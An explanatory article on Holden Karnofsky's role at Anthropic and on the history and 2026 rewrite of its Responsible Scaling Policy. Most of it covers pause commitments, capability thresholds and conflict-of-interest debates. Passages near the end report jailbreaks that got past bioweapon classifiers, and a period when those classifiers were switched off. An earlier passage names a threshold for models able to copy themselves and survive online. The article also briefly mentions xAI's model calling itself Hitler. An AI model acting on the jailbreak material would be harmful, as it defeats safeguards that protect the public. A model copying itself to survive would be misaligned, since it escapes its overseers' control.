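# Holden Karnofsky at Anthropic and the Responsible Scaling Policy

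## Who is Holden Karnofsky, and what is their job at Anthropic?

Holden Karnofsky is an American AI safety researcher who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Since January 2025 Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy, which replaced the previous version in February 2026.

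The RSP is Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version to September 2023. Other AI companies have since adopted similar policies under other names. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky defined such policies as mapping capabilities to safeguards, in the form "if our AI can do X, then we will do Y". For instance, if a model could help a random person make a biological weapon, the company would try to make it hard to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its restrictions.

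Anthropic's original policy grouped its safeguards into numbered tiers, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter tiers for more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the 2026 rewrite, the company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and beyond mostly blank because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Karnofsky and critics of the rewrite mainly disagree about whether that was a promise to stop even if competitors carried on.

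### Career before Anthropic

After graduating from Harvard in 2003, Karnofsky worked at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, where he met Elie Hassenfeld. In 2006 the two started a club whose members pooled their money and researched charities to decide where to donate it. They quit their jobs in 2007 to do this full time and founded GiveWell. Its recommendations now direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to the *Holden Karnofsky* page of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

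Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, and Karnofsky ran it as chief executive and later co-chief executive. The Berkman Klein Center describes it as one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

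Karnofsky began working on AI full time in 2023, first taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy's leadership and then returning as its director of AI strategy. That year Karnofsky also worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitch it to companies. In 2024 Karnofsky became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and wrote several papers there on the principles behind such commitments.

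According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post Karnofsky published on the day of the RSP rewrite, Karnofsky began spending a lot of time advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its first RSP, and joined full time in January 2025. The advising therefore began around autumn 2024 and seems to have overlapped with the Carnegie position.

### The job

Anthropic did not announce the hire. It became public in February 2025, when Fortune published *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) after Karnofsky had updated a LinkedIn profile. A company spokesperson confirmed the title, "member of technical staff", and said that Karnofsky reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. The reporting line matters more than the title, which almost everyone at Anthropic has. Kaplan, one of the company's co-founders, had taken over in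 October 2024 as Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force in May 2025, commits the company to keeping that position filled. Karnofsky later described the same job as "RSP advisor reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer".

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the job was to advise Anthropic on preparing for risks from advanced AI, while most of the company's staff worked on present-day products. Much of the work was deciding what to revise in the RSP and what a next-generation policy might look like. Karnofsky also led threat modelling, which means working out in detail what harms future models might cause and which safeguards each harm calls for. Karnofsky did some security planning too, where the hard part is setting priorities, because many security measures slow everyone else down. As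 of July 2025, Karnofsky personally hoped to persuade Anthropic to plan, ideally in the RSP, for the risk that a small group of people would use AI to seize power, but this was not company policy.

The introduction of ASL-3 shows more clearly what an adviser on the RSP does. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company described this as a precaution, because it had not determined that the model needed the safeguards but could no longer rule it out. The most important new measure was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' messages and Claude's replies and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic argued in a companion document, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), that these measures met its own standard.

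Meeting the ASL-3 commitments required practical work as well as research. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. Partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks. These people worked in different departments, had other priorities and did not all agree on what was dangerous. By Karnofsky's account, the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the effort through regular meetings, and Karnofsky advised on many of the questions teams raised about what the commitments required.

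Karnofsky's role grew from interpreting the policy to replacing it with version 3. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote of having "led the way in developing the new RSP" and of having pushed for the change for about a year. The push therefore began within a month or two of Karnofsky joining full time. No change of role had been reported by early December 2026.

### Reasons for joining

Part of the reason Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours for working at Anthropic was personal. A nonprofit's value in AI policy comes largely from being seen as neutral, but Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and said, "I won't be perceived that way, and rightly so." Karnofsky would therefore have faced this problem, the main drawback of working for an AI company, at any other employer. Karnofsky did not think everyone concerned about AI risk should join Anthropic, and praised the work of several outside groups.

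Karnofsky argued that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company whose models compete with the best. Such a company can develop safeguards and make them cheap enough for its rivals to copy. He compared this to solar power, which needed a lot of research money early on and then became competitive on its own merits. The classifiers, for example, took a good amount of effort to get working and more to make affordable. If a reputation for responsibility also helps a company recruit, its competitors have a reason to catch up.

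A company can also try out practices that regulators might later require, and find flaws before those practices become law. It can also gather and publish evidence about what advanced models do in testing and in ordinary use. This last benefit does not depend on anyone else's cooperation, which is partly why Karnofsky was so interested in monitoring.

These claims have some outside support. GovAI credits company policies of this kind with providing a foundation for regulation, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is good evidence that companies' voluntary practices can shape laws, but weaker evidence for taking a job at an AI company, since Karnofsky helped devise these policies while working outside the industry. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably improved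 some of its competitors' safety practices.

One objection is that a safety-minded company at the frontier makes other developers go faster, which could cancel out the good its research does. Karnofsky's answer is that most of them do not want to slow down and would race anyway. Another worry is that competition will eventually displace the safety work. Interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested that within a couple of years Anthropic might have to spend nearly everything on keeping up. Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility". He thought the company was managing to be both competitive and careful for the moment, but that this might not last.

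### The comparison with farm animal welfare

Karnofsky's confidence in changing companies directly comes largely from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare. When that work began, many advocates were staging shock protests, handing out leaflets urging people to go vegan, or hoping for an eventual ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, who favoured going to corporations instead. Advocates asked grocers and fast food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters was often enough to win a pledge, and each one made the next easier to get. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this was probably Open Philanthropy's most successful programme in terms of changing the world.

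It worked because the request was cheap for the companies and still made a real difference to the hens. Laws would have achieved more, but people fight over every line of a law. The drawback is that the approach aims only to make the situation better, without expecting to make it good, and Karnofsky accepted that. Karnofsky also said that the risk from AI could not be reduced to a low level unless government policy played an important part.

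Karnofsky did not think the comparison was exact. AI companies are bigger than the food companies and better able to ignore a protest, so pressure might have to work through the press and through employees, who care how their employer looks and can leave for a competitor. Animal advocates had to put a lot of effort into developing the standards they asked for, such as cage-free housing, and Karnofsky thought that in AI even more of the work might lie in deciding what to ask of companies and making it practical. That was one of the attractions of working inside a company, where Karnofsky could propose a "harebrained idea", find a hundred ways it failed, and fix them until something cheap and useful was left.

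Wiblin doubted that pressure would work on every company. He pointed to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose model had recently begun calling itself Hitler. The bad press had not visibly hurt xAI.

Another difficulty is that companies may break their pledges. Karnofsky estimated that companies had kept about half of their animal welfare pledges, "maybe more", and considered this pretty good. When companies broke them, advocates came back with more protests. The model therefore depends on outsiders who notice broken pledges and protest. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a supermarket still sells eggs from caged hens, but it is much harder for them to check whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. Karnofsky has also gone from funding the people who press companies to working for a company under pressure.

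### The conflict of interest

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in 2017, several years before Anthropic was founded. She is now the company's president, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is Karnofsky's brother-in-law and former roommate. Mathews and Goldman noted that the hire left three close family members in influential roles. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, and an entity belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors, which limits the founders' control.

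In July 2025, Wiblin estimated that the household's stake in Anthropic was worth tens of millions of dollars, possibly hundreds of millions. In October 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that each co-founder held about 240 million shares and had promised to give most of the wealth away. So even before the public offering, the stake was worth more than ten times the top of Wiblin's range.

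This matters more because Karnofsky works on the RSP, which can require Anthropic to delay a product, and delay costs shareholders money. Karnofsky reports to Kaplan rather than to their own spouse, but that does not help much because Kaplan is a co-founder with a nearly identical stake.

Karnofsky led one of the field's largest funders for years, and so probably has a history with many of the groups best placed to judge Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies with METR, which later reviewed the company's risk assessments. Karnofsky has also disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI through the marriage.

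Wiblin raised the financial stake, a concern he heard "pretty often": even someone "very pure of heart" might struggle to think clearly with so much at stake, and the same could be true of everyone in the room when Anthropic makes its decisions. Karnofsky called this "a totally legitimate concern" and said listeners should consider the incentives of anyone who speaks from inside a company. Karnofsky claimed never to have cared about money and said that Anthropic's success would make no real difference to the family's way of life, but added, "I don't expect people to believe me on that." Karnofsky said people should instead examine the arguments and allow for how the speaker's views might be distorted. Karnofsky thought money was an important source of distortion but not a unique one, since most people have an ideology or a personal history that distorts their judgement too.

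This is an unusually frank answer about character, but it leaves two gaps. One is that promising to give the money away does not remove the financial incentive. Karnofsky has spent most of a career directing money to good causes, and a person like that can want the shares to rise in order to have more to give away.

Wiblin also pointed out that outsiders often lack the information to judge whether a company's decisions are reasonable, so advice to look at the arguments is of limited use to them. Karnofsky agreed that this was a problem and offered no solution, saying "It's just what we have to deal with."

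## What did Karnofsky propose before joining?

Karnofsky published most of his arguments before joining Anthropic, first on a personal blog, Cold Takes, and later in work with METR and at the Carnegie Endowment. His main proposal was that AI companies should decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and delay the model if the right safeguards were not ready. It was harder to say what a careful company should do if its competitors did not wait. Some passages describe delay without mentioning competitors, while in others, a company may continue if its competitors do.

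### The Cold Takes posts

Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compared developing powerful AI to a race through a minefield. A company that moves too fast could cause a catastrophe for everyone, but moving too slowly could let a less careful developer build powerful AI first. He did not want careful developers to drop out, since that would probably leave the most powerful systems to careless ones.

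In February 2023, Karnofsky published advice for AI companies in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*. He advised them to work on making AI systems behave as intended, protect their models from theft, and avoid flashy demonstrations that would draw more money into the AI race. He also wanted them to prepare for decisions that might cost them a lot, such as holding back a profitable but dangerous model. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for doing that, so he favoured legal structures that leave a company free to put the public first. He suggested that companies could also pick investors and employees who would accept such a decision, and discuss early on when they would stop training more powerful models.

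The post contains an early if-then commitment with the details left blank. In it, a company names a capability that would make a system dangerous and the measures it will take if it sees that capability. Karnofsky thought such commitments "should generally be non-binding" because it is hard to predict the future well enough to write binding ones. He thought a company that had made one would still be more likely to do the right thing when doing so hurt profits.

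That June, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* gave a fuller example, in which a model seems able to copy itself and survive on the internet without human help. Under a voluntary standard, the company would not deploy it, or build much more powerful models, until outside experts had tested its security and the company had explained publicly why it believed the model was safe. Karnofsky called this standard "squishy". A company could choose a lenient auditor, or abandon the standard and face no consequence beyond having to disclose that it had done so.

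Karnofsky thought even a weak standard would put some pressure on companies. It might also become a stricter law later, because governments like to copy what already works and hire the people who run it. He took seriously the risk that the standard would slow down only the careful companies. He hoped less careful ones would have trouble attracting talent and customers, though Wiblin's example of xAI gives some reason to doubt this.

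### METR's proposal and the case for a conditional pause

METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023, when the group was still called ARC Evals. METR credited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with "framing and language". The text is therefore good evidence of a position Karnofsky helped present, but not of his exact views.

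METR wanted each policy to state which abilities would be too dangerous for the company's current protections, which protections it needed, and how it would test its models. METR also wanted the policy to say how outsiders could check that the company was following it, and whether the company was prepared to pause if it could not improve its protections quickly. Some abilities, such as automating AI research, might require protections that depend on scientific breakthroughs. METR wrote that in such cases a company "might commit to an indefinite pause".

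METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. On 26 October 2023 it edited the text to make this clearer, after readers worried that it was offering RSPs instead of regulation, or conditional pauses instead of an immediate global pause.

Karnofsky addressed the same worries a day later in *We're Not Ready*. Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) at between 10% and 90% if AI powerful enough to transform the world arrived fairly soon. Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared these views, governments would impose a global pause on making general-purpose AI more capable and on building more of the hardware for it. The pause might last decades, perhaps with small steps forward whenever the danger was negligible.

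But most people did not share those views, and Karnofsky was unsure whether a partial pause would be good. A ban only on large training runs would let hardware and methods keep improving, so progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Loose rules might drive careful people out of AI development while others raced ahead. He guessed that a US law against training runs larger than those of the time would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without progress on international enforcement. An executive order that the next president was likely to overturn would be bad.

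Karnofsky's case for RSPs was that more people could agree to them. Some people thought the risks were far-fetched. Others thought researchers would solve the problems in time, or that staying ahead of other countries mattered more. Few of them would support an immediate pause, but Karnofsky thought they could all support pausing under certain conditions. Someone who expected tests to find nothing dangerous would give up little by agreeing. Once people accepted that a pause might be necessary, they could revise the conditions later.

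One reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would extend to a long pause on hardware, which could effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia. The agreement Karnofsky hoped for could also be shallow, because people who sign up expecting the conditions never to be met may object if a test shows that they have been met.

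### How an if-then commitment works

By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published detailed policies, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by a summit in France the following year. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) explained the idea these policies shared. A company matches safeguards to capabilities and promises to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. Such a commitment needs a capability threshold, which Karnofsky called a tripwire, and tests of how close a model is to it.

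Karnofsky's main example was chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make them, but a model could give expert advice to anyone who asked. He set the threshold at a model that could give a non-expert a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The non-expert might have a college education, $50,000 and six months.

The most direct test, giving people the model and seeing whether they succeed, would be unsafe. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, though this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert stand in for a future model and advise volunteers over a messaging app, to find out where advice helps most. In 2024, companies mostly used cheaper tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology.

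These cheap tests are much better at ruling danger out than at proving it. If a model answers the questions worse than people without advanced AI to help them, it is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert, and the company can continue with its usual safeguards. If the model does well, it might still be of little use in a laboratory, so the company needs harder tests. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by requiring stronger safeguards when a model seems close to the threshold, before anyone has shown that it has crossed it.

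The company must then reliably prevent even determined users from getting the dangerous advice. It could train the model to refuse, use other AI models to watch for harmful requests, or try to remove the knowledge from the model. A separate team would try to defeat these protections, and the company would accept them only if the team failed. The company must also make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse.

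A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky added that this probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs that a model is approaching the threshold.

In 2024 there was little outside enforcement of companies' commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic planned to keep their boards informed and bring in outside auditors. Karnofsky sketched a timeline in which more institutions would publish commitments over the next one to two years, followed by formal industry standards and independent audits. Regulation could follow once companies had shown which practices worked, perhaps as soon as two years later. Meanwhile, government AI safety institutes could publish their own advice on thresholds, which would show how far companies' policies fell short of what an outsider would ask for.

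Karnofsky acknowledged that the approach had limits. The science was so new that many of the tests and safeguards might soon look ill-conceived, and the commitments might not be ready in time if AI advanced quickly. Tests could never completely rule out a dangerous ability, since better prompting or further training might reveal it later. The commitments were also better suited to sudden catastrophes than to harms that build up through many small incidents.

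### Choosing the thresholds

Companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024) proposed some criteria that December in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. There should be a plausible account of how an AI ability would lead to harm, and the ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards should be difficult, because a company can adopt easy ones straight away without an elaborate commitment. The possible damage should be very high, with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Karnofsky gave fraud as an example of a serious harm that might fail this last test, because early cases would lead banks to improve their defences, perhaps before the losses became large enough.

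The last criterion was that the threshold be specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test anyone could run in practice. If a model passes such a test, its company has no practical way left to show that the model is safe, so Karnofsky thought the company should arguably assume that the model may well have the ability and act accordingly. Six candidate thresholds seemed to meet the criteria.

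| Capability threshold | Main danger | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could cause a catastrophe | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help |
| Helping a state with moderate resources develop far more damaging weapons of this kind | More states could run secret weapons programmes | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally need top experts |
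| Raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Large attacks on power and water plants, or theft of secrets | Cyber specialists use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Defenders cannot fix the flaws fast enough | Security researchers see whether the model makes them much faster |
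| Making professional persuasion much more cost-effective | Manipulation of elections | Experts compare AI with methods such as TV advertising in randomised trials |
| Automating AI research, or greatly speeding it up | AI advances too quickly for safeguards to keep up | The model attempts AI researchers' work, and developers watch for faster progress |

The evidence for the six thresholds is uneven. Covid-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, so a biological weapon plausibly could meet the standard for damage. Karnofsky thought the case was probably weaker for the two cyber thresholds, partly because a model that finds software flaws also helps the people who fix them. For persuasion, the best response might be to let everyone use the model, since a ban would favour people willing to break it.

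Karnofsky thought the automation of AI research required the broadest preparation. He estimated that each top company had at most a few hundred people on frontier research, and that a model able to replace them could be like adding hundreds of thousands more. The other dangers on the list might then arrive in quick succession. He wanted security strong enough to stop well-resourced spies, a plan for detecting models that seek power, and possibly international coordination to keep the race from turning violent.

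Karnofsky and several collaborators had made rough estimates of the damage from each threat, but nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis. He offered the list as a starting point for debate.

### Releasing imperfect policies early

Six days later, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024) defended publishing commitments in this unfinished state. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of a specific kind of accident, and drug regulators can ask for trials. Nobody could study the dangers of future AI models in these ways, and mature methods might take decades to develop. Some people wanted to delay AI until those methods were ready, and others wanted to delay regulation, but Karnofsky found both positions unappealing because the wait could be so long.

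Karnofsky wanted AI companies to develop their safety policies the way they develop products, by releasing a "minimum viable product" before they have complete knowledge, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He thought they were revising their policies too slowly. Governments would find this approach harder, because every change to a law can start a new political fight. They could require companies to have policies with certain features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. They could also set up expert institutes with limited powers, or pass broad liability laws and let courts deal with individual cases.

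The essay is less convincing on how outsiders should judge the revisions. Karnofsky suggested that critics pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies update their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list. A company could do both while weakening its policy each time. Karnofsky mentioned that Anthropic had already revised its policy to gain flexibility, but gave no way to tell a useful correction from a retreat.

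### Escape clauses

An escape clause also lets a company drop a commitment without revising it. METR suggested one in 2023 because RSPs might otherwise slow down careful developers while careless ones rushed ahead. Under the clause, a company could continue if it believed the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including "advocating intensively for regulatory action". This was a change from February, when Karnofsky had advised AI companies against trying to get governments to pay more attention to AI.

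The METR clause was meant to be hard to use quietly. A company using it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that "their scaling is no longer safe". It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that would apply to every developer, including itself.

The version in the main text of the September 2024 Carnegie paper is much looser. It lets a company stop keeping its commitments if someone who does not follow them is "close to building more capable models than ours". The company does not have to try anything else first or admit that its own work is unsafe. But Karnofsky referred readers to METR's more detailed wording and quoted it in a note. That wording calls the situation "dire" and has the company consult the US government. He hoped this situation was not imminent, because the developers likely to build the next generation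 of leading models had shown interest in if-then commitments.

Elsewhere in the paper, Karnofsky wrote about delay without mentioning competitors. In the basic definition, companies will delay if needed, and in the weapons example, a company without the safeguards should not even store the model. Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic's policy "commits to pause AI deployment and development as needed". Someone who read only these passages could reasonably expect a unilateral pause.

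Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that RSPs alone were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than companies' own rules. The Carnegie paper warns against expecting voluntary commitments to "stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities". His hope of keeping risks low therefore rested on laws that would bind every developer, with companies' policies as a first draft of those laws. This fits his later statement, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. But the definition he gave most prominently in 2024 still included delay and left out the exception.

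## Why did Karnofsky want to drop the implied promise to pause?

Karnofsky thought the old policy would soon require Anthropic to stop work unilaterally, which would do little to reduce the risk from AI. He began pushing for a change in February 2025 and gave his reasons a year later in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said he mainly wanted to fix design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not new. Anthropic's announcement gave politics more weight, listing an "anti-regulatory political climate" among three causes of the policy's problems. Karnofsky acknowledged that people at the company gave different accounts of what had changed.

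### The verdict on the old policy

Karnofsky judged the old policy largely by how well it worked as a forcing function, a public goal that makes a company act because missing it would be embarrassing. Its clearest success was in resistance to jailbreaks. He believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak for help with weapons without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. He was less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

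Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky posted, doubted that this was a success. In a comment on the post, he estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours of work, which would hardly delay a serious attacker. But the jailbreak he cited involved a chemical weapon, and Anthropic's new protections then covered only biological ones. One of the people behind that jailbreak replied that they later got past the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and that the exploit they reported no longer works.

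Anthropic also had a gap in its own protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could access, from May 2025 to April 2026. While the gap was still open, Karnofsky credited the policy with getting many departments to apply the same protections.

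The policy had mixed effects on security. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that soon after Anthropic adopted it, the security team said it needed more people to comply, and got them. The company also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights because the files are large. Karnofsky thought this was a good bet, but worried that Anthropic had neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attacks.

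Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop skilled employees from stealing weights they were authorised to use, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic could probably have met without the new controls.

The main problem was the requirements beyond ASL-3, which people generally understood to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable attackers "currently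 not possible".

Preparations for ASL-4 therefore lacked the urgency of the work on ASL-3. Staff could gamble on approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky compared this to running a 5K, where trying to beat your personal record makes you faster than trying to beat the world record. The old policy based its requirements on what would make the risk low, without considering what the company could achieve.

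Karnofsky accepted some of the blame. In 2023 he already doubted that a company could protect its weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He assumed that companies would object to goals they could not meet, and that everyone would "figure something out" later. Habryka had also told Anthropic staff for years that such protection was out of reach, and he reports that almost all of them dismissed the warning. His warnings support Karnofsky's view of the requirements, but they also mean Anthropic could have seen the problem much earlier.

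### Pressure on risk assessments

Karnofsky argued that unreachable requirements also made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require the company to pause or slow down. That could badly damage Anthropic and, in his view, bring little public benefit. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he expected staff to find it easier to be honest if an unwelcome finding no longer triggered a pause.

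The LessWrong user aysja drew a different conclusion, arguing that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate risk, there is reason to doubt that the company can govern itself at all. Removing the pause also leaves the conflict between safety and commercial success in place. Karnofsky replied that the pressure was psychological, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and did not come from executives. This fairly answers the charge of bad governance, but it does not show that the pressure will go away. A company that sells AI models still has good reasons to prefer a finding of low risk.

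In the first test under the new policy, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Removing the threat of a pause was not enough to make the analysis rigorous, though one weak report does not prove that staff were slanting their findings.

### The grey zone

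Karnofsky's case against a pause depends heavily on what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can no longer show that a risk is low but also cannot convince others that it is high. METR's 2023 proposal assumed that a company in trouble could warn governments of an immediate danger. Karnofsky now thinks companies will lose the ability to rule out danger long before they can prove it.

Karnofsky's example is biological weapons. He wrote that more than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial whose results were forthcoming. Anthropic also said it had supported a laboratory trial with ambiguous results, and complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

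Neither named the trial, but it was very probably the one that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) described six days before Karnofsky's post. Anthropic staff helped design the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of it. "Forthcoming" does not quite fit a trial that was already public, though Karnofsky may have written that passage earlier.

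The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked on harmless versions of the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

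So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and people with AI tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

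Still, one of the trial's organisers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's answers. Such a trial would not reassure everyone. Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) had argued weeks earlier that existing models raised the risk, and that safety assessments put too much weight on hands-on skill.

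All this supports Karnofsky on one important point. If Anthropic had paused in May 2025 because it could not rule out danger, the evidence that followed would have done little to help it defend the decision. But the size of the grey zone depends partly on how much companies spend on studying the risks. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is very little for a leading AI company, and the METR post proposes running such studies about twice a year. Four new frontier models came out during this trial, so the results of regular studies would still lag behind new models, though by less.

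### Why rivals would welcome a pause

A pause might be worthwhile even in the grey zone if other companies followed, but Karnofsky thinks too many of the people building AI do not believe in the risks or do not mind taking them. They would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to be at the frontier. He told 80,000 Hours that the prisoner's dilemma explains "almost nothing" about the problem, though many people who worry about AI see the race that way, with every company preferring to slow down but continuing because the others might not.

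He thought that even if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He would like it to slow, all else equal, but he thought losing careful people would do more harm than the extra time would do good.

Karnofsky accepts the moral idea behind the prisoner's dilemma view. He agrees that littering, for example, is wrong partly because the world would be better if everyone who thinks like you stopped. But he thinks his decision to leave the race would have little connection with the decisions of people who think nothing like him.

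The argument is weaker if the leading companies are more alike than this. Karnofsky granted in the same interview that if they all had RSPs, and each went ahead only because the others might, they should be able to solve the problem. He thought a couple of "actual defectors" would change that. One commenter on his post pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have policies of this kind, at least on paper. So it matters which companies would refuse to slow down. Karnofsky wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, but he declined to name them, so readers cannot check the claim.

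The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that by endorsing the logic of the race, Anthropic makes other companies less willing to accept sacrifices for safety and encourages those that want to go ahead regardless.

### Could a pause be a credible warning?

Karnofsky expected that, in the politics of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money. He agreed that in some circumstances people could take a pause as a sincere warning, because it would hurt Anthropic so much. He also argued that the leader of a race is the most credible person to propose a draw. If Anthropic fell behind, its calls for everyone to slow down might carry less weight.

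Karnofsky did not rule out pausing. In July 2025, he said that if he ran an AI company, he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less certain cases, he would ask his policy team whether stopping would influence governments or other companies. By February 2026, he had a private document on the circumstances that would justify a pause, and he thought he might adapt it for publication. He did not want to turn it into a commitment because he had "very low confidence" that he could define those circumstances well enough in advance.

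This is mostly a political forecast, and Karnofsky offers no precedent for it. He also treats political will as something Anthropic has to work around. I.M.J. McInnis, another commenter, replied that the company's leaders could help create that will by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky's conflict of interest also matters, because outsiders have to rely on his judgement and cannot tell what evidence would persuade him while the document stays private.

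### Why not wait and use the escape clause?

Anthropic could have kept the old policy until a pause was due, and then used its escape clause. Under that clause, which Mowshowitz quotes from version 2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

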